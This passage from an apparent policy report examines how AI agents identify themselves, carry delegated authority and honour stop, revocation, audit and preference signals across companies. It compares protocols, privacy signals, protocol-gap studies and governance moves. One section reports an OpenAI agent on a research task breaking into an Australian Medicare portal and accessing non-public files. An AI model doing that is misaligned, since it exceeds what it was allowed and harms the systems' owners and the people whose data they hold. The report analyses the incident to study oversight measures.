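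The other AAuth is an entirely new protocol. Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, gives each running copy of an agent its own key. He also introduces the person server, a service that the traveler chooses to represent them. Hardt edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, but he argues that it suits programs that know in advance which services they will use, whereas agents find services as they go. The bank can choose how much it needs to know:

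| Mode | What the bank learns | Who establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent is calling | The agent's provider |
| Resource-managed | Which person it acts for | The bank's own login |
| Person identity | Which person it acts for | The person server |
| Person-server authorization | The person and the access they agreed to | The person server |
| Federated authorization | The person and the result of the bank's own policy check | The bank's access server |

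With person-server authorization, the payment would work like this:

1. A contacts B with a token from the traveler's person server.
2. B shows that token to the same person server and asks for one that identifies the traveler to the bank.
3. B presents the new token to the bank, which returns a signed description of the access B needs.
4. B takes the description to the person server, which compares it with the task the traveler approved and can ask the traveler about it.
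5. The person server issues a final token that works only with B's key, and B uses it at the bank.

The bank learns which person B acts for and what access that person agreed to. The tokens don't name A or B, though the bank can see the key B signs with. The person server keeps the description of the approved task, and the bank sees only a fingerprint of it. Unless the final token includes the $900 limit, the bank has to rely on the person server to enforce it.

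### Credentials the bank can check itself

The bank would not have to rely on a person server if the permission came with the request. A decentralized identifier (DID) lets its holder prove control of a key without depending on one central issuer. A verifiable credential is a signed statement that can refer to a DID. The Decentralized Identity Foundation promotes both and hosts KYA-OS, one of the competing specifications.

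In this kind of design, the traveler could sign a credential that lets A spend up to $900 on the trip. A could then sign a second credential that lets B pay the airline $840. B would sign its own payment request and send it to the bank with both credentials. The bank would check all three signatures and make sure the second permission fell within the first.

The bank would still need to know that the traveler's identifier belonged to its customer, which the traveler might confirm once in the bank's app. The bank's software would also have to determine what "the trip" covers, because a signature can prove that someone granted a permission but doesn't clarify vague terms in it.

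### What a signed Agent Card proves

Before handing over the payment, A may read B's Agent Card, the A2A description of what an agent can do. B's operator can sign the card. If A trusts the key, the signature shows that the key's holder approved the card and that nobody has altered it since. For example, A can detect whether an attacker has changed the web address on a copy of the card in a directory.

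The signature doesn't show that the description is true or that the software at that address behaves well. It also can't show that B acts for this traveler, because the operator may have signed the card months before the traveler asked for a flight. And if A fetches the key from the same website as the card, an attacker who controls the website can replace both.

### What InterSAGE adds

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose an identity card that a registry signs after making checks of its own. The card links B's key to B's developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs. They write it as

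card = Sign(identifier ‖ public key ‖ S_max)

where the registry signs, ‖ joins the items, and S_max is the full set of permissions B may ever use.

When A and B meet, they check each other's cards, and their session gets only the permissions they have in common. If A may spend up to $900 and B may take payments of up to $5,000, the session allows payments of up to $900. A mistake in either company's own policy can reduce that limit but not raise it.

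Zou and colleagues also want a signed credential for every skill or tool an agent advertises, and a signed record of what the agent does. They cite Cisco's finding that 26% of the agent skills it analyzed had security vulnerabilities, but signing a skill wouldn't remove them.

Their claim that an attacker who takes over the operator's systems can't substitute different code seems too strong. The registry checks the code when it issues the card, so the bank would need another check to know what B is running at the time of the payment. Somebody also has to run the registry, and every bank that relied on the cards would have to trust it.

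Zou and colleagues report no measurements of InterSAGE's speed, cost or security. They call their work a positioning paper and leave benchmarks and detailed proofs to later publications. They compare InterSAGE with more than 50 related efforts and conclude that it is the only one to cover identity, discovery, trust negotiation and accountability together, but the comparison is based on described features rather than tests.

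The table shows what the bank could verify if each design worked as intended.

| Design | B or its operator | The traveler | The $900 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Yes | No | No |
| Visa's protocol | Yes, if Visa has approved B | Only with separate proof | Only with separate proof |
| OAuth exchange, as in AIMS | Yes | Yes, if the bank trusts the issuer | Only if the token includes it |
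| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | Only the agent that asked for the token | Yes, from personal details | No |
| AAuth (Hardt), person-server authorization | B's key, but not its name | Yes, if the bank trusts the person server | The person server checks it |
| DIDs and credentials | Yes, if a credential names it | Yes, once linked to an account | Yes, if the bank's software understands it |
| Signed Agent Card | Yes, if the bank trusts the key | No | No |
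| InterSAGE | Yes, if the bank trusts the registry | Not from B's card | Yes, if the session's permissions include it |

### Why the second handover is harder

The traveler gives the job to A, and A delegates the payment to B. The traveler is present for the first handover and can log in and approve A's access, but may be asleep by the second. In Trent's experience, the user's identity is usually lost within two steps, and the agent's own account is used instead.

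Even if B passes on everything it received, the bank may have no relationship with the company that runs A. The IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an August draft, points out that two such organizations usually have no agreement that covers the interaction. It would take a million separate agreements to link each of 500 agent companies with each of 2,000 banks. A shared trust scheme would need only 2,500 memberships, but every member would have to accept its rules.

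The same draft says that each handover should only be able to narrow authority. It adds that with ordinary tokens, often only the issuer's own policy enforces this rule, so an outside party such as the bank can't confirm that it was followed. InterSAGE builds the same rule into signed permissions.

Hardt disagrees with the rule. His example is a flight-booking service that has to charge a card through a payment processor, which neither the user nor the first agent could do directly. If the booking service could only use permissions that the first agent already had, it might be unable to take the payment. He would let the person server judge each step separately.

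The two positions are closer than they look, because the type of action can change from "book" to "charge" while the limits on amount, recipient and deadline all become stricter. A standard could require those limits to narrow without requiring A to have permission to charge cards. But the companies would have to agree on what the limits mean, and Hardt notes that earlier attempts at this went badly. One OAuth extension for detailed permissions works within a single service but becomes unmanageable across many. Adoption of another system, User-Managed Access, stalled because organizations couldn't agree on what permissions meant beyond their own systems.

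### After the November meeting

By December 2026, none of the designs had become a finished IETF standard covering the whole chain. AIMS had made the most formal progress among the broader proposals. Kasselman and colleagues started it as a personal draft, and by September the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted it. Adoption means the group will work on the document, not that it has approved the contents. The July version was meant to become an informational guide to existing standards.

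Hardt's AAuth was in its twelfth version on 25 September but was still an individual draft. It listed four software implementations, all "exploratory". Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, reports that Hardt's draft has since become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard. A separate draft by Rosenberg and White, also called AAuth, expired in April.

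Work on tracing a whole chain was at an even earlier stage. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request, made in May, for an IETF session on the subject. It was declined in July, but Flanagan lists an AUDIT session among those held in November. Such sessions usually help the IETF decide whether to form a working group.

### Rivalry, technical problems or youth?

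Rivalry does not yet seem to be the main obstacle. There is little sign of two or more finished designs that could each carry the traveler's authority to the bank, or of companies putting off a choice between them. The groups also overlap. Hardt thanks Aaron Parecki, one of the people behind AIMS, for feedback on AAuth, and the acknowledgments in both documents include the identity specialist Karl McGuinness. Web Bot Auth, Visa's protocol and AAuth all use the same standard for signing web requests, which is also an option in AIMS.

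A conflict could still develop. AIMS requires the bank to consider the agent's identifier, while most of Hardt's modes deliberately withhold it. A bank whose rules require the identifier would have to reject many AAuth tokens, unless it ran its own access server, which receives the agent's details. A standards war would follow if the OpenID Foundation and the IETF finished incompatible standards on this point and large companies backed each one.

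An unsolved technical problem is the most plausible explanation when a request crosses company boundaries. To test this, a travel company, a payment company and a bank could all try the same design. If the bank still couldn't check the $900 limit, rivalry couldn't be the reason. If the check worked within each design and failed only when the companies used different ones, rivalry would be a much better explanation.

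IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by one of the people behind AIMS, is more optimistic about the technology: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." This is persuasive for agents inside one company. Token exchange has been available there for years, but the traveler's identity often disappears because using the agent's own account is easier. The argument is less persuasive for a bank dealing with strangers, since existing standards don't specify whose word it should accept.

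The field is also very young. Hardt's latest version added the token that identifies a person and removed the field that listed earlier agents, which are major changes for anyone who had already written software. Rosenberg and White left part of their central procedure as "details to be filled in". If the field's youth is the main cause of low adoption, the designs should stabilize over the next year or two and adoption should rise without any merger or mandate. If the designs stabilize and companies still don't use them, the more likely explanation is that companies gain too little from doing so.

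Web Bot Auth is as new as many of its competitors, so its lead suggests that incentives matter. A website benefits as soon as one agent signs its requests, whereas proof of the traveler's permission helps the bank only if the traveler's service, A and B all support it.

### Identifying the agent can expose the person

Better identification also creates a privacy risk. Flanagan warns that agents could reveal much more about people than web browsing does. Someone might ask an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Those instructions include details about their health, finances and career plans, while a record of visits to airline websites would show only that they wanted to fly.

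Nobody in the chain needs all of that. The airline may need to know about the medical condition, and the bank needs the amount and the account, but a common identifier would let companies combine what each of them knows. This privacy objection is weaker for the bank, which already knows its customer, than for the dozen airline sites that A might visit without buying anything.

A signature reveals less about each person when more people share the key behind it. If a company uses one Web Bot Auth key for a million customers, a website learns very little about any one of them. But if the traveler runs a personal agent from their own domain, the same kind of signature could identify them everywhere. Hardt points out a similar problem with giving every agent its own identifier. Each agent in his system belongs to one person, so its identifier works as a pseudonym for that person on every site.

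Hardt's solution has the person server give each business a different pseudonym for the traveler, so the airline and the bank can't match their records by comparing names. They could still match them if the same agent contacted both, because an agent uses the same key everywhere. In the trip, agent A would contact the airline and agent B would contact the bank, so the keys would differ. Hardt also removed the list of earlier agents from the tokens, partly because businesses could see from it which tools a person used.

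Hiding the agent's name keeps a website from favoring one company's agents or shutting out another's. Flanagan notes that some businesses have a commercial reason to care, since an agent can compare prices and buy a ticket without its user seeing an advertisement. But hiding the name would also make it harder for a bank to refuse an agent product it knew to be unsafe.

Kasselman and colleagues would limit what each token contains and prefer, where possible, tokens that the bank can't read by itself. The bank asks the issuer what such a token means and receives only the details it needs. This keeps personal information out of the token, but the issuer can see when and where the traveler's agents use the token. A person server sees even more because it handles every authorization request. Hardt calls it a high-value target for attackers and relies partly on the traveler's freedom to choose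 another provider.

Credentials can avoid this central record if the bank checks them without contacting the issuer, and the traveler could use a different identifier with each business. InterSAGE's persistent identities work against that separation, as do some plans for accountability. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from May, aims to make it possible to reconstruct everything from the user's original intent to the final action. That record could include the traveler's job interview.

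## Stop, revocation, audit and preference signals between agents

A business can know who sent a message and still ignore it. Websites did this for years with Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked them not to track people across the web. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, is just as simple, but companies have paid millions of dollars to settle cases that involved ignoring it. Comparing the two helps to judge the signals that agents need to stop a task, withdraw a permission, keep a record or respect a limit.

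### Why websites could ignore Do Not Track

With Do Not Track switched on, a browser added the line "DNT: 1" to its requests for web pages. Firefox introduced the setting in 2011, and the other major browsers followed. They all used the same format, so there was no standards war. The dispute was about what a website had to do when it received the signal.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's standards, set up a working group in September 2011 to decide what Do Not Track should require. Privacy advocates wanted advertising companies to stop collecting data about people's visits to unrelated sites. The companies were willing to stop using that data to choose ads, but they wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as market research. Under the companies' interpretation, someone who switched on Do Not Track would see different ads but be tracked almost as much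 as before.

In 2012, Microsoft said that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers objected that the signal was supposed to express a person's choice, and that a signal sent by default was indistinguishable from one a person had chosen to send. Roy Fielding, an editor of the specification, patched the popular Apache web server to ignore the signal from that browser.

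The chairs of the W3C working group rejected the advertising industry's proposal in July 2013, and the industry's main US alliance walked out two months later. The W3C eventually published a definition of tracking, but the companies that did most of the tracking hadn't agreed to it. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few browsers and websites had adopted the result.

From 2014, California law required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, but a site could comply by disclosing that it ignored the signal.

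### How Global Privacy Control gained legal force

A group of browser makers, publishers and privacy researchers launched Global Privacy Control (GPC) in October 2020. It also adds one line to each request, "Sec-GPC: 1", but the line has a narrower meaning, that the person doesn't want the website to sell or share their data. California law already gave residents the right to refuse such sales and defined "sale", so the designers didn't have to negotiate a definition with advertisers. The state's rules also required businesses to treat a browser signal as a valid refusal.

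In August 2022, the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle California's claims, which included ignoring GPC. In 2025, the health publisher Healthline paid $1.55 million and the retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million in settlements that also involved the signal. Disney paid $2.75 million in another such settlement in early 2026. California said Disney had applied the signal only to the device that sent it, even when the customer was logged in to an account used on several devices. All of these cases included other violations, so the amounts were not for ignoring GPC alone.

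The potential penalty is much larger. California's privacy law originally allowed penalties of up to $2,500 per unintentional violation. If a court counted each person as one violation, a site that ignored the signal from 10,000 Californians could owe $25 million.

By the start of 2026, twelve states required businesses to honor signals of this kind. California also began requiring websites to show visitors whether they had processed the signal. From 1 January 2027, another California law will require browsers to offer a setting that sends one. When the governor signed it in October 2025, Firefox and Brave already had such a setting, but Chrome, Safari and Edge users needed an add-on. California's requirement for websites to honor the signal came several years before its requirement for browsers to offer it, so the first people who used the signal got some benefit straight away.

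### Four conditions for a working signal

The two privacy signals differ in ways that suggest a test for any signal sent to a machine that someone else controls.

| Condition | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides agree what it means | No | Yes, state law defines it |
| The recipient can verify the sender | It couldn't tell a choice from a default | The law accepts the browser's signal as the person's request |
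| The recipient has a duty to act | No | Yes, in twelve states |
| Others can detect disobedience | Rarely | Partly, through test visits and the status shown on the site |

Detection is partial because an investigator can see which advertising companies a page contacts, but not the data that the website later sends from its own servers.

How strict each condition needs to be depends on the signal. A false GPC signal costs a website a little advertising revenue, so the website can reasonably accept the signal without checking who is using the browser. A false order to stop could shut down a competitor's deliveries, so the recipient needs proof that the sender has the right to give it. That proof depends on the identity and delegation designs already described.

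The card networks created a duty by contract and Gmail created one by rejecting mail, so a duty doesn't have to come from a law. But if nothing happens to recipients that ignore a signal, they will obey it only when that suits them.

### Following a cancellation down the chain

Suppose the restaurant's agent orders cod from the wholesaler's agent, which asks a delivery company's agent to bring it. The delivery agent uses a booking tool to reserve a truck. The restaurant's owner then discovers the order is a mistake and cancels it.

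1. The restaurant's agent sends an A2A cancellation with the number of its task. The wholesaler's agent has to try to cancel, but A2A doesn't guarantee success. The task may already be finished, or be at a stage that the agent can't interrupt.
2. The wholesaler's agent gave the delivery company a separate task with a different number. The restaurant doesn't know that number, so the wholesaler's agent has to remember the connection and send a second cancellation.
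3. The delivery agent tells the booking tool to stop. In the November 2025 version of MCP, an ordinary cancellation is a notification that gets no reply, and the tool may ignore it if the work is complete or can't be canceled.
4. If the tool has already reserved the truck, stopping the software doesn't release it. The delivery agent has to make a new request to cancel the reservation.

The cancellation can get lost at any of these steps, and the restaurant may never find out. It can see a correct "canceled" status while a truck is on its way with 200 kg of cod, because that status covers only the wholesaler's task, not those further down the chain.

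"Stop" is also ambiguous, because the owner may want the agents to halt immediately, finish the current step safely, or undo what they have done. An agent that halts halfway through moving money between two accounts could leave the money in neither. A2A and MCP both have a message for stopping work, but they don't have a shared way to specify which kind of stop the sender wants across the whole chain.

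A safer design would make each agent's permission expire unless renewed by the agent above it. With a five-minute limit, no agent in the chain would start new work more than five minutes after its last renewal, even if no cancellation reached it. But a ten-minute network failure would also interrupt legitimate orders. Such an interruption may be acceptable for buying fish but not for running a cold store.

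The restaurant could ask every agent in the chain for a final report on what it stopped and what it couldn't undo, to detect disobedience. But the wholesaler might not want to reveal which delivery company it uses, and a report from a dishonest agent would prove little.

### How a withdrawn permission reaches other services

Canceling one task doesn't remove an agent's authority to start another. If a criminal hijacks the restaurant's purchasing agent, the owner needs every supplier to stop accepting the agent's access tokens.

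Many suppliers check a token without contacting the service that issued it. They verify only the signature and the expiry time, which is fast and works even if the issuer is offline. But a token that the owner has revoked still passes these checks until it expires. The supplier could ask the issuer about the token before every order, though this would add delay and reveal each purchase to the issuer.

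Short-lived tokens limit the damage. Suppose the hijacker places a $100 order every minute. If tokens last an hour and the owner revokes access at a random moment, the current token has half an hour left on average, enough for $3,000 of orders. With five-minute tokens, the average loss is $250, but the agent has to renew its token 12 times an hour instead of once.

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework offers a quicker way to tell the suppliers. The foundation approved the final version in September 2025, along with a set of standard messages for events such as a revoked session or a changed credential. For the restaurant, it would work like this:

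1. Before anything goes wrong, the supplier arranges to receive events from the company that manages the restaurant's logins.
2. The owner disables the agent, and the login company writes a signed message saying that it has revoked the agent's session.
3. The login company sends the message to the supplier, or the supplier collects it.
4. The supplier checks the signature and confirms that the message arrived.
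5. The supplier decides what to do, such as ending its own session with the agent.

This does well on the first two conditions, because the message has a standard meaning and a signature. The duty to act is weaker, because the supplier learns what the login company has done but responds according to its own policy or a contract. The supplier confirms that it received the message, but not that it blocked the agent, so the restaurant could check by trying a small purchase with the revoked token.

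The framework also notifies only the suppliers that have signed up for events. A hijacker could go to one that hasn't, and might have time to obtain tokens for a second agent. If a supplier's server has already exchanged the original token for a new one, revoking the original doesn't necessarily cancel the replacement. Someone therefore has to track every token derived from the original, or each token has to expire quickly. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) notes that existing token systems were designed for a single trust domain and few handovers.

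### Records that somebody else can check

If the hijacker's orders do go through, the restaurant and its suppliers will need to work out what happened. Each company probably has logs, but the logs may record the same order under different numbers and omit who authorized it. The IETF's audit architecture draft from May proposes that every participant keep its own records and pass along the information needed to connect them. Further evidence, such as receipts from an outside log, would make the combined records verifiable.

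One way to protect a log is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the one before it:

fₙ = H(recordₙ, fₙ₋₁)

where H is the fingerprint calculation and fₙ is the fingerprint after entry n. If someone deletes the second of three entries, the third no longer matches. But an operator who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint after the deletion, so somebody outside has to hold a copy of the latest one. That outsider would then notice the change.

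Fingerprints can't reveal an action that the operator never recorded. A missing entry is easier to detect when both sides of a handover keep logs. If the restaurant recorded an order of cod and the wholesaler didn't, at least one log is wrong. Disobedience is therefore easier to detect with auditing than with the other signals, provided that the two companies don't collude and an auditor can see both logs.

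The links between records can also break. In a reply to the proposal, the engineer Kieran Sweeney (2026) asked how a delegation chain would work when one step uses a cookie or an API key (a kind of password for software) instead of OAuth. If ten agents share a key, it may show that one of them placed the order but not which one.

The agenda for the IETF's AUDIT session in November 2026 ruled out presentations of proposed solutions. Speakers described auditing for ordinary users, for companies that set up cloud services, and for audio and text conversations. Thirty of the 90 minutes went to open discussion of what a working group should cover, and the chairs set aside ten minutes to ask the room questions.

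Flanagan's account of the meeting, published on 1 December, mentions the session but not how the attendees answered, so all that is known is that the discussion took place. The discussion didn't produce an audit standard, and a new working group would need a charter before it could start writing one.

There is little sign of rival camps here. The agenda listed five related efforts, including OAuth, so the group would need to decide early on which parts already exist. A common record format would satisfy the first condition, and signatures could satisfy the second. A company would still need a reason to keep records that might later be used against it.

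### AIPREF and the meaning of "search"

The wholesaler publishes its price list online so that customers' agents can find it, but it may not want AI companies to train models on the list. The IETF's AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) is developing a way to state this preference, either in the web server's reply or in robots.txt, the file that lists pages automated visitors should avoid.

As with Do Not Track, the format is the easy part of the group's work. A line such as "train-ai=n" is short and simple to read, but members have disagreed over which uses need their own category. Search is especially difficult because search engines now answer many questions with AI-written summaries. A newspaper may want to appear in search results without a summary replacing visits to its site, while a search company may see the results and summaries as parts of one service.

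The IETF approved the group in January 2025 and expected it to submit its two main documents that August. The group missed that deadline, and Flanagan still described the work as in progress 14 months after it, in October 2026. The delay came from a disagreement within one committee over what to include, similar to the disputes in Simcoe's study of the IETF.

Meanwhile, other groups have published their own formats. In September 2025, Cloudflare released Content Signals, which also goes in robots.txt but uses different wording and three categories: search, input to AI answers, and training. Cloudflare said it would add the signals to the 3.8 million domains whose robots.txt files it manages. A group of publishers backed a third format, Really Simple Licensing, which can also include a price.

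The three formats for stating crawler permissions could end up in a standards war, but probably a mild one, because a website can put all three in one file with little effort and a crawler can read them all. The website's owner would have a problem if the formats defined the same category differently. For example, permission for "search" might include AI summaries in one format and exclude them in another, and the crawler's owner could choose the more convenient reading.

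AIPREF also deliberately leaves out three of the four conditions. According to Flanagan, it doesn't try to enforce preferences, authenticate crawlers or determine whether an AI system has respected a preference. Web Bot Auth could help identify crawlers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI creates part of the missing duty, because companies that sign it commit to following robots.txt. Detecting violations is hardest, because a price list used in training may leave no visible trace in the model's answers.

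| Signal | Agreed meaning | Verified sender | Duty to act | Detecting disobedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a task | Partly, for one link | Depends on the login used | A2A requires an attempt | Hard beyond the first agent |
| Withdraw permission | Yes, with Shared Signals | Yes, by signature | Usually only by contract | Possible with a test request |
| Keep a record | Not yet | Possible with signed records | Depends on local law and contracts | Possible if both sides keep logs |
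| Respect a preference | Disputed | Outside AIPREF's scope | Partly, in the EU | Very hard for training |

### What two studies found missing

Two studies tried to count what agent protocols lack. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) examined whether a group of agents could use existing protocols to make a decision together. They read the June 2026 specifications of MCP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, ANP and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

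They looked in five protocols for six functions: membership, structured debate, voting, preserving minority views, referring a decision to a person, and an audit trail. Of the 30 combinations, they rated none fully supported, six partially supported and 24 absent.

That count is a limited measure of safety because it includes functions such as voting, which the restaurant's agent doesn't need in order to buy cod. Only the last two functions are close to the signals discussed here. Across the five protocols, these two make ten combinations, of which eight were absent and two partial. The partial ones were audit in MCP, which keeps some structured information about tool calls, and audit in ERC-8004, whose records are hard to alter because they are on a blockchain.

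Kang and Diponegoro's definitions are also strict. MCP lets a tool ask the user for information, and an A2A task can pause for authorization, but they rated human referral as absent in both because neither has a rule for when a decision must go to a person, such as when the agents' average confidence falls below 0.6. A company can add such a rule to A2A as an extension. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge this limit and say that nobody had yet proposed a governance extension.

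In *AgentRFC*, a preliminary study from March, Zheng and Zhang (2026) used software to search for failures in MCP, A2A, ANP and two protocols that use the initials ACP, one of which connects coding agents to editors. They extracted the rules from each specification, including 37 from MCP's documents, and turned them into a mathematical model. A program then explored every state the model could reach. When a state broke one of their 11 security principles, the program produced the steps that led there. They then ran 42 tests on real software from two of the protocols.

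The models violated the principles 33 times. One principle requires credentials to stop working when the session they were used in closes. MCP recommends but doesn't require that tokens expire. The study is inconsistent about A2A, describing revocation as unspecified in one place and partly addressed in another. Another principle requires at least one audit record for every message, which none of the protocols requires.

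Many of these failures are gaps in the specifications rather than violations of them. If a specification doesn't require records, a model of it will reach a state where a message has no record. Zheng and Zhang label such cases separately from broken rules. They found at least one broken rule. MCP's specification required servers to clean their tools' output of hidden instructions, but the project's own reference software didn't do it.

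They also modeled five ways of connecting protocols or servers to each other. Of the 21 security properties they checked, 20 failed. In one case, an action that needed a person's consent under one protocol could avoid that check by going through a protocol without one. The systems that connect protocols can drop a spending limit, as the cod order showed, and Zheng and Zhang found that those systems' actions can also go unrecorded on both sides.

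The models were small, with two or three agents and two capabilities each, so they can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. They also relied on people's interpretation of specifications that have since changed, and the study withheld some details so that developers could fix the problems first. Still, the study and Kang and Diponegoro, using different methods, both concluded that a complete audit trail depends on whoever builds the system, because no protocol they examined requires one.

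### Would a signal have helped in the Medicare breach?

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and accessed public and non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026).

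OpenAI told the Australian government about the June breach on 10 September, 72 to 101 days later, depending on the day it occurred. *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the agent had seen only aggregate data and file names, and no patient records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the breach might also have affected three other government systems.

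A preference signal would probably have made no difference, because access to the non-public files was already restricted and the agent got in anyway. Revocation withdraws a permission that someone has granted, and there is no public indication that the Australian government had granted the agent one. A stop signal could have limited the damage, but only if somebody had noticed the intrusion while it was happening and known where to send it.

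An audit signal is the best candidate. If the agent's requests had carried OpenAI's signature, the portal's staff could have seen in their own logs whose agent it was and contacted the company in June. An agent breaking into a website can't be relied on to sign its requests, so OpenAI would have had to add the signature at a point in its network that the agent couldn't control. The staff would also have had to notice that something was wrong, because the signature alone wouldn't have alerted them.

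A record on OpenAI's side could also have helped if the company had checked it promptly. How much depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach. If it found out only in September, it needed better monitoring, but if it knew in June, it already had the information and didn't pass it on.

There is no evidence that a standards war caused the delay. OpenAI didn't need a shared protocol to tell the government, because an email or a phone call would have been enough. Some of the delay in informing the public came after OpenAI notified the government. The prime minister described the breach publicly about two weeks later, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and texts showed delays within the government.

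The missing condition was more likely a clear duty to report. Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare payments, had said in its data breach plans that it could not legally compel outside organizations to share information about breaches affecting credentials it had issued. In December 2025, iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reported that the federal auditor had recommended a duty to inform the agency of incidents involving Medicare identifiers. Even that duty might not have applied here, because OpenAI said the agent hadn't accessed any patient records.

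## Which governance moves could settle the agent standards

A legal duty is one way to get companies to support a safety feature. Other moves helped end the earlier deadlocks, and the war-of-attrition model shows how those moves differ.

In the earlier example, two evenly matched camps were expected to take two years to agree. A rule that doubled their cost of waiting would cut the expected delay to one year, and so would a free licence that halved the winner's advantage over the loser. Doing both would cut it to six months.

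A gateway lets the two camps' customers deal with each other before either side wins. That helps the public sooner but can prolong the contest. If a gateway restored four-fifths of each camp's lost sales, waiting would cost a fifth as much and the expected delay would rise from two years to ten. The longer delay may be acceptable if the gateway passes on everything that matters.

A mandate or a large customer's purchasing rule ends the bargaining by making the choice for the camps.

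| Move | What it changes | Precedent | Who could make it for agents | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline, with refusal afterwards | Raises the cost of waiting | Gmail's rules for bulk senders | Large websites, cloud firms | They shut out competitors |
| Liability shift | Raises the cost of waiting | Chip cards in 2015 | Card networks, legislatures | Losses move but don't fall |
| Royalty-free licence | Shrinks the winner's prize | DKIM | Patent owners | The owner still controls later versions |
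| Neutral ownership | Shrinks the winner's prize | A2A's move to the Linux Foundation | Agentic AI Foundation | Members back rivals elsewhere |
| Gateway | Removes the need for one winner | Aircraft position broadcasts | Cloud firms, software vendors | Translation drops a safety limit |
| Rule that accepts either standard | Removes the need for one winner | DMARC | Large recipients, regulators | Recipients have to maintain both |
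| Mandate | Replaces bargaining | The FCC's choice of C-V2X | Legislatures, regulators | It fixes a weak design |
| Procurement | Replaces bargaining | Walmart's radio tags | Governments, large companies | It reaches only suppliers |

The right move depends on the cause of the delay. The two shopping protocols are in a standards war, so neutral ownership could help there. It would help little with proof of a traveler's permission, where the obstacle is mostly technical. Messages that withdraw a permission already have a finished standard, so the useful move is to attach greater consequences to ignoring them.

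### Aircraft with two kinds of radio

The US aviation regulator accepted two incompatible standards for Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) and paid to connect them. ADS-B works much like the warning radios in cars. An aircraft with ADS-B Out finds its position by satellite and broadcasts it about once a second. ADS-B In also lets a pilot see nearby aircraft on a cockpit display.

The system has two radio links. Airlines favored the 1090 MHz link, which is the international standard. The Universal Access Transceiver (UAT), at 978 MHz, was cheaper and could also deliver weather reports, which need more capacity than the 1090 MHz link has. An aircraft with only one link can't directly receive broadcasts sent on the other.

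In March 2002, Aviation Today (2002) described a "multilink gateway" that would translate signals between the two links, though it was not yet official policy. Later that year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose both links, with 1090 MHz for airliners and business jets and UAT for general aviation, which is mostly small private aircraft. The aviation journalist Warwick reported that some regional airlines might need both.

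The gateway works in four steps:

1. A small plane broadcasts its position over UAT.
2. A ground station receives the broadcast and sends it to air traffic control.
3. The station also rebroadcasts the position at 1090 MHz.
4. An airliner with ADS-B In receives the rebroadcast and shows the small plane on its display.

The same thing happens in the other direction. Controllers don't depend on the rebroadcast, because the ground stations receive both links.

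On 28 May 2010, the FAA published a rule that made ADS-B Out compulsory from 1 January 2020 in most of the busier airspace, including around major airports (FAA 2010). Aircraft at 18,000 feet or above have to use the 1090 MHz link, while those below can use either link. Many of the companies and pilots who commented on the proposal had asked for a single link, but they disagreed about which one. The FAA kept both, partly because owners had already bought equipment of each type and partly because it didn't want one group to pay for another's needs.

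Suppose 60% of low-flying aircraft use 1090 MHz and 40% use UAT, all with ADS-B In. Two aircraft that meet at random use the same link 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If ground stations cover 90% of the other encounters, the two aircraft can receive each other's positions about 95% of the time. Where there is no ground station, they can do so only 52% of the time.

#### The cost and the gaps

The FAA estimated in 2010 that the rule would cost $3.3 billion to $7.0 billion more than keeping radar, including $2.5 billion to $6.2 billion for aircraft owners and operators. The midpoint of the owners' and operators' range, $4.4 billion, is about $18,000 for each of the roughly 247,000 aircraft the FAA expected to have the equipment by 2035.

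Private owners had little reason to hurry. The FAA thought general aviation might gain up to $200 million from ADS-B Out, but had earlier estimated that the equipment would cost general aviation $1.2 billion to $4.5 billion. *ADS-B Benefits Are Limited Due to a Lack of Advanced Capabilities* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2014) reported that the FAA expected only 3% of major air carriers and 10% of general aviation users to have the equipment by late 2014. Without the 2020 deadline, many would probably have kept waiting.

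By April 2014, the FAA had 634 ground stations, but it had found gaps in coverage and wanted about 200 more. It estimated the government programme's cost through 2035 at $4.5 billion and calculated that total costs exceeded projected benefits by as much as $588 million. These figures cover the whole system, so they don't show how much the second link added.

According to the FAA's *ADS-B FAQ*, an aircraft receives rebroadcasts only if it has both ADS-B Out and ADS-B In and is within range of a ground station. Airports without coverage can pay to add it, as Truckee in California did. The FAA also accepted that the delay from rebroadcasting might rule out some future uses, such as pilots keeping their own distance from other aircraft.

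This gateway was simpler than one for cars would be. The 2010 rule lets an aircraft's position be up to two seconds old when it is transmitted, while NHTSA proposed a limit of 150 milliseconds for cars. The two aircraft links also carry the same basic facts, and the FAA set the same accuracy requirements for both, so the gateway had to convert the radio signal but not reinterpret the position data. A gateway between agent protocols can take a few seconds to pass on an order of cod, but the receiving protocol may have no field for the spending limit.

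#### Required to send but not to receive

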